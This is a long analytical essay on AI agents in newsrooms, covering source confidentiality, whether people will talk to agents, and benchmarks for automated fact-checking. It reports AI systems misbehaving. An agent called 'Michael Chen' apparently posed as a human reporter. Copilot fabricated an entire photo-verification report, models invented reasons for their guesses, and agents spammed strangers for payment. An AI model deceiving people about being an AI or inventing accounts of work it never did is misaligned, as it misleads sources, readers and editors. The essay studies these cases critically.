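A promise of confidentiality is worth more if a court can't force the reporter to break it. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) that the First Amendment doesn't excuse reporters from testifying to a grand jury. About forty states have shield laws that let journalists refuse, to varying degrees, to identify their sources, but these laws don't bind federal prosecutors. Bills for a federal shield law have repeatedly failed. The most prominent recent one, the PRESS Act, passed the House in January 2024 and died in the Senate.

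Legislators wrote shield laws with people in mind. New York's protects a "professional journalist", meaning someone who gathers news "for gain or livelihood", so an AI agent can't invoke it. The editors who directed the agent probably could, at least if they earn their living from journalism, and a court would have little reason to treat the agent's notes differently from a junior researcher's. Someone who runs a site full of agents as a hobby would have a weaker claim.

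When the law offers no protection, a reporter can still refuse to name a source and take the punishment. Judith Miller of The New York Times spent 85 days in jail in 2005 because she would not identify a source to a grand jury investigating the exposure of a CIA officer. In the same investigation, Time Inc. lost in court and gave the prosecutor its reporter Matthew Cooper's notes and emails while Cooper was still refusing to testify. If an AI agent had done Cooper's reporting, only the company would have decided whether to comply. A judge can't jail software, and although a publisher can pay fines to protect its sources, it also has to consider its shareholders.

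Investigators can often get information about sources without the reporter's cooperation. In 2013 the Associated Press disclosed that the Justice Department had secretly obtained two months of records for more than twenty AP telephone lines. The phone companies held those records and had not promised the sources confidentiality. In January 2026, the FBI searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and took her phone and computers while investigating a government contractor.

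Conversations with commercial AI services are records of this kind, and courts have already ordered companies to hand them over. In the lawsuit by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. Later that year, at the publishers' request, she ordered it to give them 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a fraud defendant could not claim attorney-client privilege for documents he had produced with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, partly because the company's privacy policy gave him no reasonable expectation of confidentiality.

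A journalist's privilege works differently from a lawyer's, and it is unclear how far a shield law would cover a reporter's prompts on an AI company's servers. The clerk has good reason to avoid being the test case. If she talks to a voice agent that runs on commercial services, one company may hold the recording, another the transcript and a third her telephone number. Some business contracts forbid the AI provider to keep any of this, and the 2025 order did not affect OpenAI customers with such contracts. A newsroom that uses agents with confidential sources needs one of those contracts or has to run the agents on its own machines.

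### When someone breaks the promise

A newspaper that breaks a promise to a source may have to pay damages. In 1982 Dan Cohen, who was working for a Republican candidate in Minnesota, gave reporters court records of an opponent's old shoplifting conviction after they promised him anonymity. Editors at two newspapers overruled the reporters and printed his name, and his employer fired him the same day. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bar him from suing over the broken promise, and he eventually won $200,000.

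This legal protection would probably survive automation, because Cohen sued the publishers. If an agent promised the clerk anonymity on a newspaper's behalf, the newspaper would have trouble arguing that the promise was the software's own. Air Canada made a similar argument in 2024, after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds, but a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay.

The clerk would, however, lose a reporter who could defend the promise of anonymity inside the newsroom. Cohen's reporters opposed naming him and were overruled, but a source generally benefits from dealing with someone who made the promise personally, will suffer professionally if the paper breaks it, and can argue with the editor or resign. An AI agent does what its publisher configures it to do, and the publisher can change the configuration when the name becomes valuable.

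Some owners of AI-native newsrooms accept personal responsibility. Ryan Merket puts his name on every article at RuntimeWire, and told Kahn that if a story is wrong or unfair, "it is my problem to fix". This is a serious commitment to readers and to the people he writes about, but it gives a confidential source less assurance, because the person who would have to keep the secret is also the owner who would gain by publishing it.

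### One reply to 113 emails

There is little evidence about whether people will talk to AI agents, and most of it comes from 2026. When Pachal's newsletter, The Media Copilot, advertised for a freelance writer, at least four applicants identified themselves as AI agents. According to Pachal, WIRED found that editors were getting a flood of such pitches every day. One applicant, Winnie, offered to interview people for case studies. Its status report to Pachal listed 113 emails to 63 organisations, no interviews and one reply, which was from Pachal.

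Pachal attributes the silence to the lack of effort behind the request. If the person using the agent didn't think the request was worth their own time, the recipient has little reason to spend time on it. This is plausible, and it would apply to well-written emails as much as to bad ones. A reporter who drives forty miles to somebody's door shows that the story matters to her, whereas an agent can send thousands of emails with little effort.

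Winnie's result is still weak evidence about AI, because strangers ignore most cold emails. *ChatGPT Prompts for Journalist Research*, a marketing page from the media-monitoring company Fullintel, says publicists get an average of one response for every 31 journalists they pitch. That figure has no visible source and concerns emails from publicists to reporters, not the reverse, but it gives a rough sense of scale. At that rate, emailing 63 organisations would produce about two replies on average, and none about one time in eight. Winnie's total is also self-reported, and a human freelancer with no clips and no known publication might have done little better.

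Other agents have made things harder for any agent that writes to a stranger. Many AI freelancers come from iLands, a startup that gives each agent a starting allowance of tokens, the units in which AI use is billed. Once the allowance runs out, the agent has to earn real money to keep running. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes iLands agents that perform useless tasks and then beg for payment. *AI agents tried to assign me reporting tasks* (Neylon, 2026), in the Dublin InQuirer, describes iLands agents that tried to get a human reporter to do reporting for them.

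Human reporters suffer from this flood too. In *A Source Thought I Was a Bot* (2026), the journalist Gabe Bullard describes spending weeks in early 2026 trying to reach a source for a story that was neither sensitive nor scandalous. She kept going silent, and eventually told him she had suspected a scam. He writes that his wording did not persuade her, but a mutual contact, whom he had met in person, confirmed to her that he was real.

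Bullard no longer asks strangers for an interview in his first email. Instead he suggests a couple of times for a call about the story, so that the person can question him first. Far more people now reply, and most of them agree to speak on the record in the same call. An agent could copy that email, but the call works because it lets the person check that Bullard is who he says he is. An agent that disclosed it was an AI would fail the check that matters most to people worried about bots. As agents send more email, introductions from mutual acquaintances become more valuable, and only a reporter who meets people can get them.

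### Michael Chen of Acutus

Agents that pass for human avoid this problem for a while. The Wire by Acutus, a news site that went online in December 2025 without bylines or a masthead, described its work as "expert-sourced journalism". In 2026 a reporter there called Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. The email revealed the article's loaded title and offered only a written exchange. Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, published on Model Republic, could find no such reporter.

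Johnston's best evidence comes from the site's code, which anyone could read in a browser. It included a field for "Suggested questions for the AI interviewer to ask" and a notice that "Interviews submitted by the agent will appear here for review". An AI detector also classed 69 per cent of the 94 articles as wholly AI-generated and 28 per cent as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, so those percentages are weaker evidence than the code. The evidence strongly suggests, but does not prove, that Michael Chen was an agent.

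There is less evidence that it obtained quotations than some retellings suggest. Many of the quotations on the site seem to have come from material already online. Johnston names one expert who answered a request, Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School. Fuller wrote on LinkedIn that he was "pleased to share my thoughts" with what he took to be a group of independent journalists. Nobody outside Acutus knows how many people Michael Chen wrote to, so the success rate is unknown.

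The site also shows what can go wrong when an agent handles delicate conversations. For an article attacking the AI-safety advocate John Sherman, Acutus contacted the clients of his video production firm to ask whether they would keep working with him. None agreed to comment, but the article reported that one had "privately indicated" that it no longer worked with him. A client who says something privately while declining to comment normally expects the reporter not to print it, and Johnston doubts that the agent respected the distinction. Other articles quote unnamed Republican operatives whose views conveniently match the article's argument. This is a clear case of Carlson's problem, since readers have to trust an outlet that will not say who runs it.

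Johnston also uses a public relations firm's client list to connect Acutus to the network around Leading the Future, a super PAC funded largely by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm a16z. He says the link "may" be real, and he has himself been a target of OpenAI's political allies. Landymore, who covered the investigation for Futurism, calls the evidence circumstantial and had no reply from OpenAI by publication. *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, by PauseAI, a campaign group that Acutus had attacked, states the case more firmly than Johnston does.

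Amanda Hoover's voice agent at Business Insider, by contrast, told people it was an AI. Whatever its faults as an interviewer, it did get people to agree to interviews. According to Pachal, they agreed because they knew Hoover and because AI was the point of the experiment.

| Agent | Did people know it was AI? | Who stood behind it | What it asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winnie | It told Pachal; probably the others too | Nobody the recipients knew | Interviews for case studies | No interviews from 63 organisations |
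| Hoover's agent | Yes | A reporter the interviewees knew | Live interviews about an AI experiment | Interviews |
| "Michael Chen" | No | A site that claimed to be independent | Written answers | At least one expert; number of attempts unknown |

Honesty can't be the whole explanation for these results. Two of the three cases fit the idea that agents lose interviews by being honest, but Hoover's agent was honest and succeeded. A known person stood behind her agent, while nobody stood behind Winnie. The requests also differed, since Fuller could answer by email about a subject on which he presumably likes to be quoted, while Winnie wanted organisations to find time for an unknown outlet. With one case of each kind, any of these differences could account for the results.

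### Thirteen experiments on disclosure

*The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, provides better evidence on disclosure. Across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, participants consistently put less trust in people who disclosed that they had used AI in their work than in people who did not. Disclosure lowered students' trust in a teacher who used AI for grading by 16 per cent, and clients' trust in a graphic designer by 20 per cent. Trust fell even when the work was a scheduling email, Pachal notes, and saying that a human had reviewed the work did not help.

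The effect was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology. Trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the use of AI. An agent that admits to being an AI therefore loses some trust at the start, while an agent like Michael Chen risks losing more later, which would also reduce trust in every subsequent request from its publisher. A newsroom that expects to deal with the same people for years is probably better off disclosing, even if it considers only its own interests.

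These experiments concern people who used AI as a tool, not an agent that asks for an interview with no person involved, which people would probably distrust more. A fall in trust of 16 or 20 per cent also cannot explain why an agent got no interviews from 63 organisations. The more important reason was most likely that the recipients had never heard of Winnie and saw nothing to gain.

### Press offices may not mind

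Much of the news, however, comes from people who want to be in it, as Sigal's figures for routine channels suggest. The freelance journalist Rosie Taylor says in Propellernet's *How AI Is Changing the Journalist–PR Relationship with Rosie Taylor* that high-volume titles now take a lot of their content from public relations. A press officer's job is to get the organisation's version published, so the officer has a good reason to answer an agent if its article will reach readers. The council's press officer, for example, could email an agent the rules on scoring bids in two minutes.

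Some evidence suggests that publicists are adapting. *The AI-to-AI funnel* (Love, 2026), on a blog run by a company that sells software to publicists, advises them on writing pitches for the bots that now filter reporters' email. This shows only that someone expects a market for such advice. None of the organisations Acutus contacted about Sherman agreed to comment, which is slight evidence in the other direction, but the question was hostile and they might have refused a human reporter too.

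The claim that press officers will deal with agents is a reasonable guess, but no one seems to have published a proper test of it. A newsroom could run one cheaply by sending the same routine question to several hundred press offices, with each message signed at random by a named reporter, a named reporter's disclosed agent, or an agent alone, and counting the usable answers. It could then repeat the test with an awkward question. Gans's account of incentives predicts that the routine question would get many usable answers and the awkward one few.

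Services that pass journalists' requests to experts are struggling with AI-written answers, and Press Gazette has identified several widely quoted experts who appear not to exist, including three in *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026). An agent that gathers quotations by email from whoever answers fastest would be easy to fool, whereas a journalist who knows a source personally can be sure that the source is a real person.

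### Using other people's sources

An outlet with no sources of its own can also report what someone else's sources said. On 28 October 2026, The New York Times reported that aides to Mary Peltola, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Alaska, had worked with national party officials to recruit spoiler candidates, including a man who shares the name of the sitting senator, Dan Sullivan. Peltola's campaign and the party committee denied it. The Times reporter Kellen Browning explained in *How the New York Times broke the story on secret candidate recruiting* (Grove, 2026) that the story began with Peltola's former campaign manager.

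The same day, the largely AI-written site Alaska News published a version, *Times reports Democrats worked to recruit Alaska's second Dan Sullivan* (2026), with a draft credited to the site and a human byline. The article credits the Times, which had interviewed 12 people and read private text messages. It also adds useful material, all from records. It reports that the court filings Alaska News reviewed contained no sworn denial from the campaign or the committee, and it describes the funding of a political group that the Times did not mention.

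The week before publication, the former campaign manager asked the Times to retract her interviews. The Times published the article anyway, explaining that her account matched its other reporting. Such a decision depends on what the reporter and source agreed at the outset, how the source seems when she asks, and who else has confirmed what she said. Alaska News did not have to make that decision, and its article was faster and much cheaper to produce than the original, but it could not have existed without the original. If readers are content with the Alaska News version, outlets that pay for months of phone calls will find it harder to recover the cost.

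### Time for the phone

AI could help source cultivation most by doing other work, giving reporters more time for people. USA Today has an agent that helps its journalists write public records requests and send them to the right agency. A newsroom leader at The Palm Beach Post, quoted in Microsoft's *USA TODAY brings AI into real newsroom workflows* (2026), mentions spending an hour on such a letter, and the page suggests that the time could go to reporting and interviews. Microsoft, which sells the software, provides no data on how journalists used any time they saved.

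Publishers decide how reporters use the time AI saves, and their record is mixed. In The Mill's *The fake journalist and AI writing our news*, the founder of the Manchester news site recalls writing about local reporters who had to produce 14 stories in a working day, mostly by rewriting press releases. If AI rewrites those releases, the reporters could spend the day at the council, or their employer could ask for 40 stories. Bullard thinks relationships are the best answer to the problem of bots, but notes that they take time and that many publishers' digital strategies have no room for slow reporting.

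Some of the time that AI saves reporters is time they would have spent building relationships with sources. In November 2026, an award-winning technology journalist announced on LinkedIn a plan to let Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent that works in the background, handle every pitch from publicists, and never to read one again. In *Pulling up the journalism drawbridge*, Mendel (2026) accepts that this would leave more time for journalism but still thinks it a change for the worse. Most pitches aren't worth reading, but a publicist who sends a dull one in March may hear of a story in September, and will be less likely to call a reporter who has never answered.

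## Verifying claims

Even a source who trusts the reporter can be mistaken. On the parks story, the reporter confirmed both the family tie and the leaked email with other people before she started writing. Most news gets far less checking, so AI systems have a lower standard to meet than journalists' ideals imply.

### How much reporters check

Tuchman (1972) called objectivity a "strategic ritual". Reporters quote both sides and put contentious words in quotation marks partly because this protects them from critics and libel suits. The Canadian journalism scholar Ivor Shapiro and three colleagues later applied the phrase to verification, after asking 28 Canadian journalists how they had checked particular stories. Nearly all of them asked sources to spell their own names, according to Poynter (2013). Some checked quotations against a recording only if they had a specific worry, and they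 generally trusted sources' accounts of their own lives. They checked small, easily checked facts but often let larger and vaguer assertions through unless these were defamatory. Shapiro called verification a "discipline of compromise" (quoted in Hong, 2013).

Shapiro's team could not check what the 28 journalists told them, and half of the journalists had recently won awards, so ordinary practice may be looser than they described. *The When, Why, How and So-What of Verifications* (Barnoy and Reich, 2019) used reconstruction interviews to compare items that reporters had verified with items they hadn't. Reporters mostly decided whether to verify by weighing risk and opportunity, or roughly how an error might hurt them and what a check might add to the story. Otherwise they believed their sources unless a conflicting belief or piece of evidence gave them a reason for doubt. Many of the checks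 were shallow efforts to get technical details right, and few were ambitious.

In Retraction Watch's *Why don’t journalists circle back to cover retractions?* (2026), Malgorzata Iwaniec-Thompson, who has studied the subject, says some reporters have as little as 15 minutes for verification. Reporters also have no systematic way to learn that a journal has withdrawn a study they covered.

A program that compared every name, date and sum in a draft with the reporter's own documents would improve on common practice, even if it missed some errors. Vaguer claims are harder to check, and AI handles some steps of that work much better than others.

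### Spotting a claim worth checking

Fact-checking organisations began automating this step early. Full Fact, a British charity, built software that scans news and transcripts for checkable statements and matches them with claims the charity has already checked. Chequeado, an Argentine organisation, has a similar program called Chequeabot. Matching saves a lot of work because politicians repeat claims. People at both organisations still choose what to investigate and write the verdicts.

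The most detailed published figures come from the social network X, where volunteers in a programme called Community Notes attach corrections to misleading posts. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe an AI note writer that they run as staff of the programme. It considers posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether the post is true. The widest feed of these posts contained 682,889 over four weeks in June 2026. A model predicted which posts would end up with a note that raters found helpful, and kept only 17 per cent of the feed. That 17 per cent included about three-quarters of the posts in the feed on which people wrote successful notes.

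That filter is efficient, but it predicts which corrections will be popular. A note needs roughly ten ratings to appear, so the model filters out obscure posts however false they are. A reporter's choice of what to check depends more on what is at stake. The council's statement that it scored the parks bids properly might have only forty readers and still be the week's most important claim to check. The reason to doubt it is in an email that does not appear in any feed.

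### Finding the evidence

Researchers test the next steps with AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checkers have already investigated. It contains 4,568 claims from 50 organisations, according to *ClaimCheck* (2025). Each claim has questions and answers that justify one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. Each also comes with about 1,000 saved web articles, so that competing systems can search the same material. In 2025, the systems that *ClaimCheck* compares chose the right verdict for 47 to 75 per cent of claims.

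Verdict accuracy alone is a poor measure because fact-checkers mostly pick claims that turn out to be false. A program could do well by answering "refuted" every time. The AVeriTeC competition therefore counts a verdict only if the system also finds enough of the evidence that human annotators found, as *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains.

The 2026 competition added images to the claims. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested six teams' systems on 352 claims, 78 per cent of them false. A verdict counted only if the system had found at least 30 per cent of the reference evidence. The winning team, HUMANE, scored 0.5455, which means its system found enough evidence and gave the correct verdict on 192 claims. The organisers' own simple system scored 0.1136.

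HUMANE's score could be much too high or much too low, because a language model judged whether its evidence matched the reference evidence, and the model agreed poorly with people. The correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings of how fully HUMANE's evidence covered the reference evidence was only 0.06. The score may be too low, because people often thought HUMANE's written evidence was sufficient where the reference also included a picture.

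Part of HUMANE's success came from loading web pages properly. The organisers' software had saved many pages as blanks or cookie notices, so the team collected the text again with an automated browser and got 24 per cent more written evidence about the claims' text. A newsroom whose AI checker finds too little evidence should first make sure that the software can read the pages it visits.

Two experiments estimate how much accuracy depends on finding the right evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) replaced the evidence the systems had found with the correct evidence, and accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) first gave a model small collections that contained the right passages, then made it search about twenty million Wikipedia passages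 or the whole set of saved web pages for the same 293 claims. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and letting the model plan its questions or choose its own searches did not recover the loss.

The two estimates are close, which is reassuring, but both come from models that are weak by current standards. Pavlíček and colleagues used one with nine billion parameters, small enough to run on a desktop computer. Stronger models write better searches and search again when needed, so the gap has probably narrowed.

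Usmanova and colleagues also found that success on one kind of claim transferred badly to others. The winner of the 2025 AVeriTeC competition scored 0.536 on AVeriTeC and zero on a set of social media posts about climate, where it had to search 394,269 scientific abstracts. On those posts, models given only the claim judged about 62 per cent correctly, beating the systems that searched for evidence. They had presumably learned how false claims about climate tend to sound. A newsroom would not want that skill, because a claim like the losing contractor's, that officials have fixed a contract for a firm nobody has heard of, could be true and still sound like many false rumours.

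### Judging it

The best models now judge claims very well when they are given the right passage as evidence. *SciTrue* (2026) reports on a competition to judge scientific claims against evidence that the organisers supplied. The system, whose models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, scored 96.2 out of 100 on the development set and 98.2 in one category of the blind test.

Checking claims against longer documents is harder. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested whether AI agents could catch false citations of court rulings by looking up the rulings. OpenAI's GPT-5 found more than 80 per cent of the misquotations and misstatements, while weaker models found about half. Almost a fifth of the rulings the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, a problem that a better model cannot fix.

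Systems also lose correct answers after finding them. In Pavlíček and colleagues' easy condition, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" to 34 claims that had a definite answer, although it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of these cases the model did not reach a verdict. In the other 18 it did, but automatic rules meant to catch unsupported verdicts overturned it. For the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the model found the sentence that refutes it and correctly explained that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

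AI systems are bad at recognising when there isn't enough evidence to judge a claim. About 21 of the AVerImaTeC test claims had the verdict "not enough evidence". HUMANE scored on none of them, the runner-up on one, and the organisers' crude baseline did best with four. Pavlíček and colleagues cite earlier research finding that small models often decline to answer when the evidence is sufficient, while large ones tend to answer when it isn't. The large models' tendency is more dangerous in a newsroom, because a reporter with an unconfirmed tip needs software to recognise when nobody knows yet whether it is true.

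These benchmarks overstate AI's ability in two ways. First, a model may have read the published fact-check during training. In *VeriTaS*, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) found that models did worse on claims published after their training data ended, and built a benchmark that adds new claims every quarter. It started with 25,000 claims from 104 organisations in 54 languages. (In Cao and colleagues' competition, most teams did better on the newest claims, but there were only 22 of them.) Second, even new benchmark claims come from published fact-checks, so a professional had usually reached a verdict on each one. The benchmarks leave out claims that fact-checkers abandoned because nobody would talk or no record existed.

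### Tracing and locating pictures

A picture editor checking a photograph of a flood wants to know who took it, where and when. The usual tool is reverse image search, which turns the picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and looks for matches elsewhere on the web. If the picture appeared online three years ago, someone has presented an old flood as a new one.

In 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten real news photographs and asked for the place, date and photographer of each. Only 14 of the 280 answers got all three right, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*. GPT-5, then newly released, got all three right in just over a quarter of its answers.

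The chatbots mostly failed because they described the picture in words and searched for those words, which fit many pictures, instead of searching for the picture itself. A ChatGPT model identified a photograph of a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco as shelling in Ukraine, since "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both. Grok identified a picture of a flood in Valencia as Venice because a man in it wore a "Venice Beach" T-shirt.

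Every model also labelled at least one real photograph as AI-generated. Chatbots make the opposite error too. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, carried a report by the news agency AFP on chatbots that failed to recognise AI-made images, including a widely shared one from the Philippines whose creator had used Google's own image tool. Microsoft's Copilot made up an entire verification report for a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar. The report listed an examination of the file's hidden data, three reverse image searches and a check of US copyright records, and concluded that John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

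Today's chatbots would probably do much better on the same test. They are several generations newer, and the 2025 chatbots mainly lacked a tool. The agents in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (October 2026) can use reverse image search and geolocation software as well as ordinary web search. Cao and colleagues recommend using several reverse image search engines, since any one may find nothing.

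Reverse image search doesn't help with a picture that nobody has published before, such as a phone video of a riot still in progress. Investigators work out where it was filmed from road signs, vegetation and rooflines, and AI is good at this. Bellingcat tested chatbots on its staff's holiday photographs in June 2025 and again that August, when it compared 24 models. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, on the Global Investigative Journalism Network's site, reports that Google's AI Mode did best. It was the only one to identify the Dutch town of Noordwijk as the location of a seaside hotel beside a Ferris wheel. GPT-5 put the beach in France, and did worse overall than o4-mini-high, an older model that OpenAI had just withdrawn, leaving newsrooms that relied on it with no way to get it back.

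By 2026 the best AI models were close to the best people at working out where a picture was taken. Georgia Tech (2026) describes a test in which three expert players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where Street View images come from, located pictures with 96 per cent accuracy, while the best of four AI models reached 90 per cent. One of the players was the reigning world champion. The test was a little easier for both sides than locating a bystander's phone video, because Street View images contain clues that such a video lacks. *GeoRC* (2026), the paper on the test, lists the camera car and the image quality among the features that the experts cited.

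The models were much worse at explaining their guesses. James Hays, one of the researchers, says that experts found many invented details in the explanations, and that these were often consistent with the right answer. He suspects that a model recognises a place such as Italy from the picture as a whole and then looks for reasons. An editor therefore can't judge a guess by its explanation, but can compare the picture with Street View or a satellite image of the place the model named. Foeke Postma of Bellingcat uses chatbots this way, to notice details he might have missed. Finding a location is one of the best verification jobs to give to AI, because a location is hard to guess but easy to confirm.

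### Claims that need a phone call

Cao and colleagues also recorded how the original fact-checkers had settled each AVerImaTeC claim. The fact-checkers had consulted someone, such as an expert or a person involved, on 30 per cent of the training claims and 17 per cent of the more recent test claims. They had used written evidence for around 85 per cent of claims. Competing systems could not consult anyone because the rules required a web address for each piece of evidence.

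An agent could telephone people, and press offices and academics might well answer it. Deciding whom to call is harder. The colleague who received the deputy head's email was the best person to confirm it, but calling him would also tell him that somebody had leaked it. Before she rang, the reporter had to judge whether he would warn the deputy head and whether he could guess that the clerk was the source. An agent instructed to confirm every document with its recipients would call him without making these judgments. The colleague also had to take a risk to confirm the email, so verification involves some of the same difficulties as cultivating a source.

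### AI-written notes on X

The largest live trial of AI fact-checking is on X. Volunteers write Community Notes and other volunteers rate them, and an algorithm shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only people rated them. X adopted the idea in September 2025. Two months later, eight AI accounts were writing 5 to 10 per cent of the notes shown to the public each day, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent in the first three weeks of May 2026. By June, Miller and colleagues' Community Writer alone was producing 52 per cent.

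The Community Writer discards most of the notes it drafts. Two versions of Grok research each post, with access to the web and to X, and write up to three drafts each. A scoring model picks the better drafts, and other models reject any that raters would probably dislike or that resemble recent failures. If a note describes a picture as old, another check compares screenshots of the post and the cited source, and requires the same picture in both. In the widest feed, the system drafted notes on 76,787 posts, submitted notes on 8,981 and had one shown on 946. After submitting a note, it monitors the ratings and withdraws the note if the first few are bad.

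X's staff measured their own system, but an outside study is also favourable. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about ten points higher on a 100-point scale. The advantage was smaller among strong partisans, especially on the right. Even so, X eventually showed 13 per cent of the AI notes, against 18 per cent of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing, because the AI could write only after enough users had flagged a post, and late notes collect fewer ratings. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. *New R Street Study*, an analysis of 423,915 notes published by the R Street Institute, a Washington think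 tank, also concludes that AI writers outperform people.

All of these results measure whether raters found a note helpful, and raters can find an inaccurate note helpful. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study that judged 97 per cent of a sample of notes about covid vaccines entirely accurate, but that study appeared in 2024, before X allowed AI writers. Li and Bakker's AI had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where there is often no authoritative page to cite. The Community Writer also learns from past ratings, so its training rewards whatever raters like, including a neutral tone and a familiar source, even when the claim is wrong. An audit of a few hundred AI notes by professional fact-checkers would resolve much of the uncertainty about their accuracy.

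Miller and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the posts with a helpful note had no human-written note, and take this to mean that volunteers were content with the AI's note. It could equally mean that nobody else looked into those posts. The difference matters for accuracy, because a volunteer who has researched a post is a much better check than one who rates a plausible note "helpful".

Raters do stop some bad notes, such as the AI drafts CJR found that treated Donald Trump as a private citizen during his second term. But a draft can do harm before anyone approves it. In October 2025 an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note wrongly stating that a new MSNBC video of crowds at a "No Kings" protest in Boston was from 2017. X never showed the note to the public, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them for a post that he later deleted. The bot eventually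 posted a correction with a screenshot of its mistake. Nobody had to answer for the error as an editor would have, though MSNBC faced public accusations of manipulation.

### One origin, many pages

All of these systems check claims against what someone has already published, so they work poorly on new information. On the day the clerk shows the reporter the email, no web page mentions that the deputy head asked for the bids to be scored again. A search for confirmation will find none, but that isn't evidence either way, because the web would look the same whether the story was true or false.

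A lack of press coverage is evidence against a claim only if the press would be expected to have covered it. GPT-5 labeled a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza AI-generated on the grounds that such a striking scene would have appeared in the press. That reasoning is sensible, but the photograph had appeared and GPT-5 had not found it. The same reasoning would reject a genuine exclusive even after a perfect search, because no other outlet would have published the story yet.

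Repetition on the web can also make a claim look confirmed. A program that searched for the Boston video that evening might have found the draft note, the senator's post and several people repeating him, all giving the date as 2017. Journalists had this problem long before bots, and the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called it the "circular circulation of information", in which reporters read and quote one another until a story seems settled. Repetition also keeps errors in old coverage alive. If fifty outlets reported a scientific finding and two reported its retraction, a search will turn up mostly the finding.

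Repeating a report adds little evidence that it is true. Suppose a reporter puts the odds that a rumour is true at 1 to 1, and a news report confirming it is four times as likely to appear if the rumour is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, one such report raises the odds to 4 to 1. A second report from an outlet that confirmed the rumour independently raises them to 16 to 1. An outlet that simply copied the first would have published the same thing whether the rumour was true or false, so its report leaves the odds unchanged.

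| What the reporter has | Odds that the rumour is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Five reports, four copied from the first without checking | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The same five, if each copier had a 5% chance of catching an error | 4.9 to 1 | 83% |
| Two independent reports | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Five independent reports | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

The third row assumes that each copier has a 5 per cent chance of catching a false report. If the first report was false, the chance that all four copiers missed the error is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. Their failure to find an error therefore raises the odds by a factor of 1/0.81, from 4 to about 4.9. Each copier would need a 29 per cent chance of catching a false report for the four copies together to count as much as one independent report. Few outlets that rewrite a rival's story in ten minutes are likely to be that careful.

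The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any others. A program that counts agreeing pages may treat five copies as five independent reports, and so rate a claim as almost certain when it has a one in five chance of being false.

Software can catch much of the copying between articles. Two articles with the same odd phrase, the same misspelt name or a link from one to the other probably share an origin, and a language model can look for these signs faster than a person. But it can't detect that two outlets separately phoned the same press officer and wrote up his answer in different words. Published articles often don't identify their sources clearly, as Reich found in Israel. A reporter who doubts that two accounts are independent can ask each person how they know. If two people tell her that two men were brothers, the second might have been at school with them, or might have read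 the same funeral notice as the first.

### Models that check other models

AI-native newsrooms often have one model check another's work. The second model's agreement is strong evidence only if it makes mistakes independently of the first, because a model that shares the first one's mistakes is likely to miss them.

They make many of the same ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine AI judges went wrong on the same items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 would mean that one judge's mistakes gave no hint of the other's and 1 that they always erred together. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

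effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. If the correlation stays the same, even a thousand judges would equal fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 5.1 per cent of the items. If their errors were independent, we would expect this on fewer than one item in the whole test.

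A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent, but the others sometimes outvoted it. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

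*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer and when they are more accurate. A newsroom can therefore benefit somewhat from using checkers from different companies, as Redazione Zero does with the two agents that gather its news. That benefit will probably shrink as models improve, though they will also make fewer errors.

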